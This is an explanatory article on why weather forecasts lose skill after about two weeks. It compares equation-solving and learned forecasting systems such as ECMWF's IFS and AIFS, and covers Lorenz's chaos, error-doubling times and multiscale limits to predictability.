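# Why Weather Forecasts Fail Beyond About Two Weeks, and What This Means for Forecasting from Patterns

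## How is the weather forecast, by solving equations and by learning from past data?

A weather forecast is an estimate of the future state of the atmosphere, computed from an estimate of its present state. Small errors in the starting estimate grow with time, so forecasts become less accurate further ahead. At around two weeks, the errors are so large that a forecast for a particular day is on average hardly better than a guess based on what is normal for the season.

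Two kinds of model forecast the weather today. An equation solver steps the physical equations of the atmosphere forward in time on a grid, which meteorologists call numerical weather prediction. A learned forecaster is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose coefficients have been adjusted using past weather so that it maps the present state of the atmosphere to the state some hours later. Learned forecasters became competitive with equation solvers only in the 2020s. Their success bears on a common claim about prediction in general, that forecasting from past patterns works up to some critical point, beyond which forecasters have to solve the governing equations.

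The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Reading, England, runs both kinds of forecasting system side by side. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) solves equations, and its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) has learned from past data.

### The governing equations

Seven numbers describe the air at any point: its pressure, density, temperature, humidity, and the three components of the wind. Lynch's *Numerical Weather Prediction* gives seven equations that together determine how these numbers change, given the starting state, the boundary conditions, and the outside sources of heat and moisture.

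Most of these equations are bookkeeping. Conservation of mass means that the density of air falls where the flow spreads apart and rises where it converges. Conservation of energy means that air cools as it expands, warms as it contracts, and also responds to heating from outside, such as sunlight. Conservation of water means that the humidity of a moving parcel of air changes only through sources and sinks such as evaporation and condensation. A gas law ties pressure, density and temperature together. What remains is momentum, which is Newton's second law for air on a rotating planet:

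∂V/∂t + (V·∇)V + 2Ω × V + (1/ρ)∇p = F + g

V is the wind, t is time, Ω is the Earth's rotation, ρ is density and p is pressure. The first term is the change in the wind at a fixed place. The third is the Coriolis effect, which comes from the planet's rotation, and the fourth is the push from high pressure towards low. The right side contains friction, F, and gravity, g.

The second term, (V·∇)V, describes how the wind carries itself along. If the air upwind is moving faster, that faster air will soon arrive. The wind enters this term twice, as the carrier and as the thing carried, which makes the equation nonlinear. For example, if the wind at a weather station is 10 metres per second and increases by 2 metres per second for every 100 km upwind, this term alone strengthens the wind at the station by about 0.7 metres per second each hour. If every wind on the map doubles, the difference in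 speed between the station and the air upwind also doubles, and that air arrives twice as quickly. The wind at the station then strengthens by about 2.9 metres per second each hour, four times the earlier rate. If the equation were linear, doubling the winds would only double the rate, and one could work out how an error develops without knowing the weather around it. But in the real atmosphere an error in the wind changes the flow that carries it, so how the error develops depends on the weather at the time.

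### What an equation solver does

Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so forecasters approximate. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, tried this during the First World War and published the result in 1922. His predicted change in pressure was about a hundred times too large. Lynch attributes the error mainly to the starting data, which were inaccurate and out of balance with one another. He considers the method sound, and today's solvers still use essentially the same one. The first computer forecasts ran in 1950 on a machine called ENIAC. They treated the atmosphere as a single layer, with grid points 736 km apart and a time step of three hours. ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts now have a grid spacing of about 9 km.

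A modern forecast begins with observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft, ships and balloons. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) puts the total at around 800 million a day. ESiWACE, a European project on high-resolution simulation, lists 6,599,680 columns of air in the 9 km grid, with 137 levels in each. Five variables at every point come to about 4.5 billion numbers for a single moment, more than five times the number of observations collected in a day. The observations are also unevenly spread. Conventional instruments are scarce in the Southern Hemisphere, so forecasts there depend heavily on satellites.

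Data assimilation fills the gaps by blending the observations with a previous forecast. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* gives a simple case. To start a forecast at 12:00, take the six-hour forecast that began at 06:00 and correct it with the observations of 12:00. Meteorologists call the earlier forecast the background and the corrected state the analysis:

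analysis = background + K × (observation − background)

The weight K depends on the typical size of the errors in the background and the observations. If the background puts a town at 10 °C, a thermometer there reads 12 °C, and both are typically wrong by one degree, K is one half and the analysis is 11 °C. If the thermometer is typically wrong by two degrees, K drops to one fifth and the analysis is 10.4 °C. In practice K is a huge matrix, so a reading in one place can correct other variables in other places. ECMWF's system uses 12 hours of observations at a time. It searches for the state that best fits both the observations and the background, allowing for the errors of each (ECMWF, *IFS Documentation*, 2026). The result is good but never exact, because the observations and the model are both uncertain.

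The solver starts from the analysis and steps forward in time. At each grid point it computes how fast every variable is changing, multiplies that rate by a short time interval, adds the result to the current value, and repeats the process from the new state. In a simple scheme, the interval must be short enough that nothing travels further than one grid cell in a step, or the computed values grow without limit. On a 9 km grid, a signal moving at 100 metres per second would limit the step to 90 seconds. ECMWF's model can take longer steps because it traces air back to where it came from. With a simple scheme, halving the horizontal grid spacing doubles the number of points in each horizontal direction and the number of steps, so it takes roughly eight times as much computation.

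Some processes are too small for even a fine grid to represent. An individual storm cloud may be smaller than a grid cell, and so are the eddies that mix heat upward from the ground. Together, these processes strongly affect the large-scale flow, so the solver estimates their effect from the variables on the grid, using simplified formulas. This is called parameterization. The *IFS Documentation* lists such formulas for radiation, turbulence, convection, clouds, exchange with the surface and the drag of mountains. The one for deep convection, for example, assumes that storm clouds use up the energy available to rising air over a set time, without following individual clouds. ECMWF's *Atmospheric physics* describes the approach as a mixture of statistical methods and simplified physical models.

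### Reanalysis, the record of past weather

A learned forecaster needs a long and complete history of the weather, but raw observations have many gaps. Meteorologists fill these gaps through reanalysis, in which they run data assimilation on decades of old observations with one fixed version of an equation solver. This gives a value for every variable at every grid point. Most learned forecasters use ERA5, a reanalysis produced by ECMWF. It runs from January 1940 to the present in hourly steps, on a 31 km grid with 137 levels up to a height of 80 km.

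ERA5 is therefore part measurement and part model, and it blurs small, violent features. When Storm Egon reached the French coast near Dieppe in January 2017, instruments recorded a gust of 40.6 metres per second. The strongest gust in ERA5 was 32.7, according to *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues. ERA5's successor, ERA6, has a 14 km grid and gives 38.7, but ECMWF expects to publish its first data only towards the end of 2027.

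### What a learned forecaster does

The method fits in one line, which Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write in this form:

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

Here x is the state of the whole atmosphere, NN is the neural network, and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. The network is trained on pairs of states Δt apart, mostly from about 40 years of ERA5. Forty years contain about 58,000 states when sampled every six hours.

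*AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AIFS network is trained. The network takes the present state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. For the upper air, a state consists of wind, temperature, humidity and the height of pressure surfaces at 13 levels, on a grid much coarser than that of the IFS. The data also include rain, cloud and conditions at the ground. A loss function, here the average squared difference, measures how far the prediction is from the ERA5 data for that time. The computer then adjusts the network's coefficients slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this 260,000 times, each time using 16 examples from the years 1979 to 2022.

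Choosing the weights in the loss function takes judgement. Moldovan and colleagues give more weight to air near the ground than to air high up, and they give little weight to vertical motion because ERA5's data on it are unreliable.

To forecast beyond six hours, the network takes its own output as its next input, and a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Small errors can accumulate this way, so a second round of training has the network forecast from its own output, starting with 6 hours and gradually lengthening to 72. This round uses ECMWF's operational analyses, the starting states of its daily forecasts, in place of ERA5. The whole training takes about three days. A ten-day forecast then takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

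Learned forecasters are pattern-based in the sense that they are given no law of physics, such as an equation of motion. Everything they contain about how air moves comes from fitting coefficients to data. ECMWF likewise describes AIFS as learning "statistical patterns of atmospheric behaviour". Forecasts made this way are not guaranteed to conserve mass or energy. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes forecast negative rainfall, or more rain from convective clouds than from all clouds together. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both faults by building limits into the last layer of the network. These limits rule out impossible values of rain and cloud, but the motion of the air is still computed from the fitted coefficients.

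AIFS still depends indirectly on physics, because an equation solver helped to make its training data and each forecast starts from the analysis of the IFS. The two kinds of model differ in how they compute the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. The solver mainly uses physical laws, while the network uses only the relationships it has fitted to its training data.

### Ensembles and scores

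No analysis is exact, and a single forecast doesn't show how reliable it is. Forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states or with random changes to the model along the way. ECMWF's ensemble has 51 members and runs up to 15 days ahead. As ECMWF's *Data assimilation* explains, one member starts from the best available analysis, and the other 50 have small perturbations to the starting state and the model. If 40 of the 51 bring rain to Paris next Saturday, the raw estimate of the chance of rain is 78%. Members that stay close together suggest a more predictable situation than members that scatter. Learned forecasters can form ensembles too. The one in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) starts from the same perturbed states as ECMWF's solver and is trained with a loss function that scores the whole set of members against what happened.

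Two scores dominate comparisons between models. For the root-mean-square error, one squares the error at each point, averages the squares and takes the square root. The anomaly correlation (ACC) compares departures from the seasonal average. If f′ is the forecast's departure at a point and o′ the observed one, then

ACC = Σ f′o′ / √(Σ f′² × Σ o′²)

A value of 1 means that the two patterns of departures match perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. Here is an invented example with four towns, in degrees Celsius:

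| Town | Seasonal average | Observed | 3-day forecast | 12-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| B | 14 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| C | 18 | 17 | 16 | 19 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The observed departures from the average are +2, +2, −1 and −3, and the 3-day forecast's are +3, +1, −2 and −2. Multiplying the two departures for each town and adding the products gives 6 + 2 + 2 + 6 = 16. The squares in each set add up to 18, so the ACC is 16/18, or 0.89. The root-mean-square error is 1.0 degree. For the 12-day forecast, the same calculations give an ACC of 0.39 and an error of 2.3 degrees.

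Without the subtraction, regular seasonal differences would make almost any forecast look good, as ECMWF (2015) points out. In the example, the seasonal averages alone have a plain correlation of 0.93 with the observations. Used as a forecast, they would have an error of only 2.1 degrees, which is smaller than that of the 12-day forecast. More generally, when a forecast's departures from the seasonal average are as large as the real ones, its squared error exceeds that of the seasonal average if the ACC is below 0.5. The usual threshold of usefulness is slightly higher, at 0.6, below which ECMWF considers that the forecast positions of large weather systems no longer have value.

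A change that improves one score may not improve the other. Halving all the departures in the 12-day forecast leaves its ACC at 0.39 but reduces its root-mean-square error from 2.3 to 2.0 degrees. Forecasting smaller departures can reduce this error because a storm forecast in the wrong place counts twice, once where it failed to appear and once where it struck. Networks trained on squared error therefore smooth their forecasts at longer ranges, as Moldovan and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging the members of an ensemble also smooths the forecast, and it raises the ACC as well because the details on which the members disagree largely cancel. The ACC of ECMWF's unperturbed forecast typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9, and that of its ensemble mean around day 10.

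## Why do small errors in the starting state grow?

In the late 1950s Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a simple computer model of the atmosphere. It had twelve variables, whereas a modern model has billions. He needed artificial weather that never repeated itself to test statistical forecasting formulas. In *The Essence of Chaos*, Lorenz (2005) recalls that he once decided to repeat part of a run in more detail, so he restarted the computer with a line of numbers from an earlier printout. An hour later, the computer had simulated about two months, and the new weather looked nothing like the weather in the original run.

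Lorenz suspected a faulty vacuum tube, but a fault would have caused a sudden break, and the two printouts diverged gradually. At first they agreed, then they differed by one unit in the last decimal place, then by several, then in the place before that. The cause was rounding. The computer stored six decimal places but printed three, so a stored value of 0.506127, in the American Physical Society's example, was printed as 0.506. Lorenz had typed in the rounded numbers to start the second run. Both runs used the same equations, so the starting state alone accounts for the difference. The difference doubled about every four days, and at that rate an error of 0.000127 grows past 1 in 13 doublings, or 52 days. Lorenz recalled that the two runs stopped resembling each other in the second month.

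Emanuel (2011), in *Edward Norton Lorenz*, dates the episode to 1961, but Lorenz says he had already described it at a symposium in Tokyo in 1960. Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, in *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961*, report that some of the leading forecasters there were sceptical. If the real atmosphere amplified errors as the twelve equations did, no forecast for a particular day months ahead could succeed, because nobody measures the wind to one part in four thousand. Meteorologists now call this exponential growth of small differences sensitive dependence, or deterministic chaos. It is deterministic because chance plays no part, so Lorenz would have got the same weather again if he had typed in all six decimal places.

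### Three equations for a heated fluid

Lorenz wanted a simpler example, in which he could see exactly what was happening. In 1961 his colleague Barry Saltzman showed him seven equations for a fluid heated from below, with one solution that refused to settle down. Four of the seven variables soon shrank to almost nothing, so Lorenz kept the other three. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studies these equations:

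dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = −XZ + rX − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

Lorenz's equations describe a layer of fluid that turns over in rolls, with warm fluid rising on one side of each roll and cool fluid sinking on the other. X is the strength of the overturning, and its sign gives the direction. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid. Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady decrease between the warm bottom and the cool top. The constant σ is the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its thermal conductivity, r is the strength of the heating relative to the level at which the fluid starts to move, and b depends on the shape of the rolls. Lorenz used σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, which are still the usual values.

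The products XZ and XY make the equations nonlinear. They arise because the fluid carries its own heat, much as the term (V·∇)V in the equation of motion arises because the wind carries itself along. Meteorologists call this transport advection, and Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, considers it probably the process most responsible for the weather's unpredictability.

But nonlinear equations need not be chaotic. When r is below 1, all motion in Lorenz's fluid dies out. When r is between 1 and 24.74, the fluid can turn over steadily in one direction or the other, and small disturbances to this steady motion fade away. At r = 10, for example, two runs that start close to the same steady state draw together, although the equations contain the same products XZ and XY as at r = 28. Both steady states become unstable only when r is above 24.74. The type of fluid matters too. Saltzman's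 σ of 10 suits water, while σ for air is about 1. If σ is below b + 1, or about 3.7, steady overturning is stable however strong the heating. Lorenz thinks that if Saltzman had chosen air, he would probably never have seen a reason to single out the three equations.

Chaos requires nonlinearity in any system whose variables stay within limits. Lorenz argues this with the example of a butterfly whose wing flap eventually changes the temperature in Phoenix by 10 degrees. In a linear system, a disturbance a hundred times as strong would have a hundred times the effect, so a seagull could change the temperature by 1,000 degrees, which is impossible.

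At r = 28 the fluid never settles. Its state spirals outward around one of the two steady states until it passes a critical distance, then crosses over and circles the other. It makes one or more circuits there before crossing back, and the number of circuits follows no regular pattern. Plotted with X, Y and Z as coordinates, the path traces out two wings. Runs from quite different starting points soon end up on the same wings. The wings are an attractor, a set of states that a system moves towards and then stays on.

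Lorenz found that the volume of a small ball of starting states in his model shrinks to 0.00007 of its original size in a single circuit, yet neighbouring states move apart. Both are possible because the ball stretches in one direction while it flattens in another. Since the states must stay within limits, the stretched ball has to fold back on itself. Lorenz concluded that each wing, which looks like a single surface, is an infinite number of sheets packed extremely close together.

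### How an error grows

The growth of errors follows from the equations by subtraction. Write any such system as dx/dt = F(x), where x stands for all the variables together, and start a second run from x + δ, where δ is a small error. Subtracting the first run from the second gives the equation for the error:

dδ/dt = F(x + δ) − F(x)

In Lorenz's equations the only difficulty is with the products. If the errors in X and Z are δX and δZ, the error in XZ is

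(X + δX)(Z + δZ) − XZ = X δZ + Z δX + δX δZ

If both errors are around a thousandth, the last term is around a millionth, and one can drop it. Treating XY in the same way leaves

d(δX)/dt = −σ δX + σ δY

d(δY)/dt = (r − Z) δX − δY − X δZ

d(δZ)/dt = Y δX + X δY − b δZ

These equations are linear in the errors, so an error twice as large grows twice as much. But their coefficients depend on the present state. In the equation for the error in Y, the error in X is multiplied by 28 − Z, which is 18 when Z is 10, zero when Z is 28, and −12 when Z is 40. The same error can therefore grow quickly at one moment and shrink at another. In a later model of the atmosphere with 28 variables, Lorenz found that errors of a size typical of observations took from a few days to a few weeks to become intolerable, depending on the circulation at the time.

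To describe the whole system with one number, mathematicians average the growth over a very long run. The result is the leading Lyapunov exponent, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov:

λ = lim (1/t) ln(|δ(t)| / |δ(0)|), as t → ∞

Here |δ| is the size of the error, which must start small enough that the dropped terms stay negligible. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues explain in *Predictability* that a system has as many Lyapunov exponents as it has variables. A small sphere of starting states turns into an ellipsoid, and each exponent gives the rate at which one of its axes lengthens or shortens. Almost any error has some part along the fastest-growing axis, and that part eventually dominates. If λ is positive, the error grows on average as e^(λt) and doubles in a time of ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

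For Lorenz's three equations, λ is about 0.9 per unit of model time, so small errors double about every 0.77 units, which is roughly the time taken for one loop around a wing of the attractor. The three Lyapunov exponents add up to −13.7, which is why volumes in state space shrink even though errors grow.

The leading Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate of vanishingly small errors, but errors in real forecasts are larger. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* points out that large errors generally grow at a rate determined by the largest motions in the system, so the leading exponent may be irrelevant to their growth. Weather forecasters therefore usually measure the doubling time of errors directly by comparing pairs of model runs.

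### Why the growth stops

The 1963 paper also contains an even simpler system, simple enough to follow an error by hand from beginning to end. Each circuit of a wing ends with a peak in Z, and Lorenz noticed that the height of one peak almost exactly determines that of the next. He idealised this relation as a rule for a number M between 0 and 1. The next value is 2M if M is below one half and 2 − 2M if it is above. The table applies this rule to the two numbers from the printout.

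| Circuit | Starting from 0.506127 | Starting from 0.506 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.506127 | 0.506000 | 0.000127 |
| 4 | 0.098032 | 0.096000 | 0.002032 |
| 8 | 0.431488 | 0.464000 | 0.032512 |
| 11 | 0.548096 | 0.288000 | 0.260096 |
| 12 | 0.903808 | 0.576000 | 0.327808 |
| 13 | 0.192384 | 0.848000 | 0.655616 |
| 14 | 0.384768 | 0.304000 | 0.080768 |

The difference doubles exactly eleven times in a row. By then the two numbers lie on opposite sides of one half, so different parts of the rule apply to them and the doubling stops. After that, the difference rises and falls irregularly. Its long-run average is one third, which is also the average difference between two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1.

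This levelling off is called saturation. It also happens in the atmosphere, because temperatures and winds stay within limits. According to Lorenz, errors grow more slowly as they get larger, until a forecast is no more accurate than a realistic state of the atmosphere picked at random.

A forecast at saturation is worse than the seasonal average, because its departures from that average are as large as the real ones but unrelated to them. In a town where the temperature typically differs from the average by 4 °C, always forecasting the average gives a root-mean-square error of 4 °C, while a random but realistic forecast gives √(16 + 16), or 5.7 °C. A forecast there loses its advantage over the seasonal average once its error reaches 4 °C, while the error is still growing.

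Lorenz also remarked that someone who knew nothing of the equations could forecast from the pattern of past peaks, by plotting each peak against the next. The forecasts' accuracy would depend on how exact the plot was and how exactly the forecaster knew the latest peak. Even with a perfect plot, an error in the latest peak would grow with every circuit, just as it does for someone who solves the equations.

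### What better measurements can buy

Lorenz considered a general theorem, not the three equations, to be the main result of his 1963 paper. A system with a finite number of variables, all of which stay within limits, must eventually come very close to an earlier state. If small differences stayed small, the system would then nearly repeat its past. A system that never settles into repetition must therefore amplify small differences. Apart from regular cycles such as day and night and the seasons, nobody has seen the weather repeat itself, though Lorenz cautioned that nobody has observed the atmosphere forever. He concluded that no method can forecast the sufficiently distant future without exact knowledge of the present. This applies to forecasts from patterns as much as to forecasts from equations. The theorem does not show how fast the differences grow. As far as Lorenz could tell in 1963,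 the forecasting limit for the atmosphere might be a few days or a few centuries.

Once the doubling time is known, the calculation is short. The forecast remains useful until the initial error has grown to the largest error one is willing to tolerate:

T = doubling time × log₂(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose the wind in the starting state is wrong by 1 metre per second and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 8 metres per second. The error reaches that limit after doubling three times. In the mid-1960s, a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney had the builders of the first global models run pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and it estimated that errors double every five days. At that rate, three doublings take 15 days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the two-week figure to this estimate, which came from a single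 model by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa.

By 1970 the doubling time in newer models was closer to three days, and by the early 1980s it was about two, which would reduce the 15 days in the example to 9 and then to 6. It fell because the newer models had finer grids, which represent smaller features of the weather, and errors in these grow faster. But the formula makes the range look too short, because errors grow more slowly once they are moderately large. It also leaves out faults in the model. Lorenz reports that ECMWF's forecasts drifted away from the real weather faster than from one another, which would not have happened with a perfect model.

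Doubling times are easy to misread because some refer to the error's amplitude, or size, and others to its variance, the square of the amplitude. If the variance doubles every day, the amplitude grows by a factor of √2 each day and takes two days to double. If better instruments then cut the initial amplitude to a tenth, the variance falls to a hundredth and takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 days to grow back, so the forecast stays useful for 6.6 days longer. Anyone who took the one-day doubling time to refer to the amplitude would expect a gain of only 3.3 days.

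At this rate, each extra day of forecast requires an initial error about 29% smaller. Ten extra days require an error 32 times smaller, and thirty extra days an error about 33,000 times smaller. But Emanuel notes that in a system like Lorenz's three equations, one can forecast accurately as far ahead as one likes by making the initial error small enough. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) makes the same point.

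*How Far Can We Trust Chaos* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) calculates how precision limits reliable prediction in the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in which each number x is followed by 4x(1 − x). On average an error doubles at every step, so each extra decimal digit of precision adds log₂(10), or about 3.3, reliable steps. A calculation with 16 digits gives three reliable digits for about 43 steps, and one with 100 digits does so for about 322.

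The logistic map also has an exact solution, which is very rare in chaotic systems. After n steps,

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ), where θ = arcsin √x₀

Jumping straight to step 1,000 with this formula doesn't avoid the build-up of errors. A computer has to round θ, and the factor 2ⁿ doubles the rounding error with every step, so the exact solution stays accurate for no more steps than step-by-step calculation. Angelidis and colleagues removed this limit for the logistic map by calculating with exact fractions in an equivalent system, which follows the same rule as Lorenz's peaks, and then converting the results. No error built up, however many steps they took. This works only because they chose the starting number themselves and so knew it exactly.

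The starting state of a physical system has to be measured. Physics in Action's *Why do weather forecasts go wrong* uses the example of a double pendulum, which is chaotic like the atmosphere. In principle, we could forecast the pendulum's motion as far ahead as we liked by measuring its starting position and speed more and more accurately, but the explainer says this does not work for the atmosphere.

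## Is there a forecast limit that better measurements cannot remove?

Lorenz's three equations describe rolls of a single size. The atmosphere has motions of every size, from weather systems thousands of kilometres across to eddies less than a millimetre across, and the small ones change much faster than the large ones. In his 1969 paper *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz proposed that in some fluids with motions of many sizes, two almost identical states become as different as two randomly chosen states within a fixed time, however small the initial difference.

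Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect because Lorenz had it in mind in 1972, when he asked in a talk whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz explained in the talk that errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside the system double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. Perfect observations of everything larger than a few kilometres would still leave errors at smaller scales, which would eventually spread to the low-pressure system.

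Palmer illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose the observations are perfect and a solver can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead, limited only by the coarseness of its grid. Halving the grid spacing confines the initial error to smaller motions, where errors grow faster. If they grow twice as fast with each halving, the first halving adds 3.5 days to the forecast, the second adds 1.75 days, and the third adds less than a day. The total forecast range never exceeds 14 days, however fine the grid.

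### Adding up the times

Palmer chose the factor of one half for illustration. The real factor depends on how long an error takes to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* restates Lorenz's answer, which is about one turnover time of the larger eddy. The turnover time is the eddy's size ℓ divided by its typical wind speed u, or roughly the time it takes to go round once.

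How the turnover time depends on size follows from an argument that the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1941. In three-dimensional turbulence, large eddies pass their energy to smaller ones, which pass it on in turn, until viscosity, the internal friction of the fluid, converts it to heat. In a steady state, the same amount of energy moves through every size each second. An eddy has energy proportional to u² and hands it on in about one turnover time, ℓ/u, so the rate is u³/ℓ. If this rate is the same at every size, u is proportional to ℓ^(1/3), and

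turnover time = ℓ/u ∝ ℓ^(2/3)

An eddy half as large therefore turns over in 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, of the time. If T is the turnover time of the largest eddy, an error that starts at an infinitely small scale reaches the largest eddy after

T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = T / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T

The sum has infinitely many terms, but it is finite because each step upward from the small scales takes so little time.

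Other kinds of flow can give a different result. Meteorologists describe a flow by its energy spectrum, E(k), the share of the kinetic energy at each wavenumber k, where a larger wavenumber means a shorter wavelength. Kolmogorov's turbulence has a spectrum proportional to k^(−5/3). For a general spectrum k^(−p), the turnover time is proportional to k^((p−3)/2), and ECMWF (2017) points out that the sum of turnover times is finite only if p is less than 3. When p is exactly 3, eddies of all sizes take equally long to turn over, so every halving of the initial scale adds the same amount of time.

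The table shows how much this matters. It assumes, for illustration, that an eddy 400 km across turns over in 24 hours. It also assumes that the forecast starts with all eddies up to a certain size wrong and all larger ones exactly right.

| Largest eddies wrong at the start | Hours until the 400 km eddy is wrong, k^(−5/3) | Hours until the 400 km eddy is wrong, k^(−3) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 24 | 24 |
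| 100 km | 39 | 48 |
| 50 km | 49 | 72 |
| 25 km | 55 | 96 |
| 12.5 km | 58 | 120 |
| 6.25 km | 61 | 144 |
| Infinitely small | 65 | No limit |

With the k^(−5/3) energy spectrum, an observer who knows everything larger than 12.5 km could extend the forecast by less than seven hours by measuring everything smaller, whereas with k^(−3), each halving of the smallest measured scale extends it by another day.

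The same reasoning shows what is wrong with assuming a constant doubling time in the formula for forecast range. In Kolmogorov's turbulence, an eddy's turnover time is proportional to the square of its speed, and Boffetta and colleagues take the doubling time of a wind error to be the turnover time of eddies whose speed is about as large as the error. An error half as large then doubles four times as fast. If an error of 1 metre per second doubles in four hours, an error of 0.5 metres per second doubles in one hour, and an error of 0.25 metres per second in fifteen minutes. The doubling times of ever smaller errors, from one hour down, add up to only 80 minutes, so even a vanishingly small error reaches 1 metre per second within that time.

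### Which spectrum the atmosphere has

The atmosphere has both spectra. *Atmospheric Predictability* (Durran and Gingrich, 2014) sets up its model using measurements from commercial aircraft. In these measurements, the spectrum follows k^(−5/3) at wavelengths below about 400 km and gradually steepens to k^(−3) at longer wavelengths. The atmosphere is much wider than it is deep, so its largest motions are nearly two-dimensional, and theory predicts a k^(−3) spectrum for two-dimensional turbulence.

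*Predictability in Rotating Turbulence* (2022) notes that the sum of turnover times diverges in two dimensions, so long-range forecasts of the large-scale flow would be possible if it behaved like a two-dimensional fluid. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) finds that, in the two-dimensional equations studied there, the interaction of many scales can even make the large-scale motion more predictable, contrary to Lorenz's picture.

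But whether the sum is finite depends only on its small-scale terms, and at those scales the atmosphere's energy spectrum follows k^(−5/3). There are only a few doublings of scale between 400 km and the largest weather systems. Errors take about the same time to spread through each one, so these doublings add a fixed number of days and the total stays finite.

The sum gives proportions, because an error need not take exactly one turnover time to move up a scale. For an actual range, Lorenz divided the motions into bands, each with wavelengths twice as long as the next. For each band he calculated the average energy of the error, Z, from an equation of the form

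d²Zₖ/dt² = Σ Cₖₗ Zₗ

The coefficient Cₖₗ measures how strongly an error in band l speeds up the growth of error in band k. Lorenz stopped the growth in each band when the error there reached saturation. Durran and Gingrich report that, in these calculations, errors at wavelengths between 100 metres and 1 km can spoil the forecast of motions about 10 km across within a few hours.

Lorenz's model has a well-known inconsistency. He derived its coefficients from the equation for two-dimensional flow, which produces a k^(−3) spectrum, but emphasised results for a k^(−5/3) spectrum, even for large weather systems. In *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Rotunno and Snyder (2008) repeated the calculation with equations that do produce k^(−5/3). Errors spread to larger scales almost as before, and they concluded that the spectrum matters far more than the choice of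 equations. This resolves the inconsistency for scales below 400 km, but it doesn't justify extending k^(−5/3) to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Estimating the length of the limit therefore requires more realistic models.

### From storm clouds to the jet stream

To follow an error in a weather model, researchers measure how far the winds in an ensemble drift apart. A common measure is the difference kinetic energy (DKE). For N members with west–east wind u and south–north wind v,

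DKE = (1/2N) Σ [(u − ū)² + (v − v̄)²]

The bars stand for the average over the ensemble, and the sum runs over its members. DKE is therefore half the variance of the wind across the ensemble, where the half comes from the formula for kinetic energy. If four members have west–east winds of 8, 10, 12 and 14 metres per second at some place, and the same south–north wind, the DKE there is 2.5 m²/s². If both components of the wind typically differ from their seasonal averages by 10 metres per second, DKE saturates at 100 m²/s².

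Tiny starting differences grow in three stages. In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz identify the stages by calculating which process contributes most to the error near the tropopause, the top of the layer that contains most weather.

Small forecast errors grow first in storm clouds. A tiny difference in temperature or humidity can determine whether a storm forms, and a storm releases a large amount of heat as its water vapour condenses. If one forecast has a storm where another has none, the two soon differ strongly over a few kilometres.

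The difference then spreads far beyond the original storm. Air rises in the storm and flows outward at the top, and the heating sends out gravity waves, in which buoyancy makes air bob up and down. Craig and Selz attribute this stage to the divergent wind, the part of the wind that flows out of some areas and into others.

By the third stage, the error has reached the large waves of the jet stream. The rotational wind, which circulates around high- and low-pressure systems, moves air to slightly different places in different forecasts. As the highs and lows shift, the error grows over many days until it saturates.

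Today's forecasts start with errors large enough to skip the first two stages. Craig and Selz find that these errors grow through the rotational wind from the beginning because they already affect the large-scale flow. The first two stages appear only in experiments that start with much smaller errors.

### How far away the limit is

Meteorologists distinguish between two limits. The practical limit is how far ahead forecasts reach with today's models and starting data. The intrinsic limit is how far ahead they would reach with a perfect model and almost perfect starting data. Nobody has such data for the real weather, so the intrinsic limit can't be measured there. Researchers estimate it by using a solver to forecast weather that the same solver simulated. This makes the model perfect by construction, and researchers can make the starting error as small as they like.

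In *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (2018), Falko Judt compared almost identical simulations of the whole globe, run on a mesh with a spacing of about 4 km, fine enough to represent large storm clouds directly. In the first two days, the differences between them grew through storms and other small-scale processes, much as in turbulence with a k^(−5/3) spectrum. From then until about day 13, they grew with the large weather systems, as in a flow with a k^(−3) spectrum. Judt estimated the forecast limit at two to three weeks.

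A year later, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues published an experiment with two of the most advanced forecasting models, ECMWF's and the next-generation American one. According to Penn State's *Predictability limit*, they gave the models nearly perfect starting states for two real events, a cold surge in northern Europe and heavy rains that caused floods in China. The simulations remained reasonably accurate for about two weeks. At the time, useful mid-latitude forecasts reached nine or ten days, so Zhang and colleagues expected that better data and models could add four or five more days.

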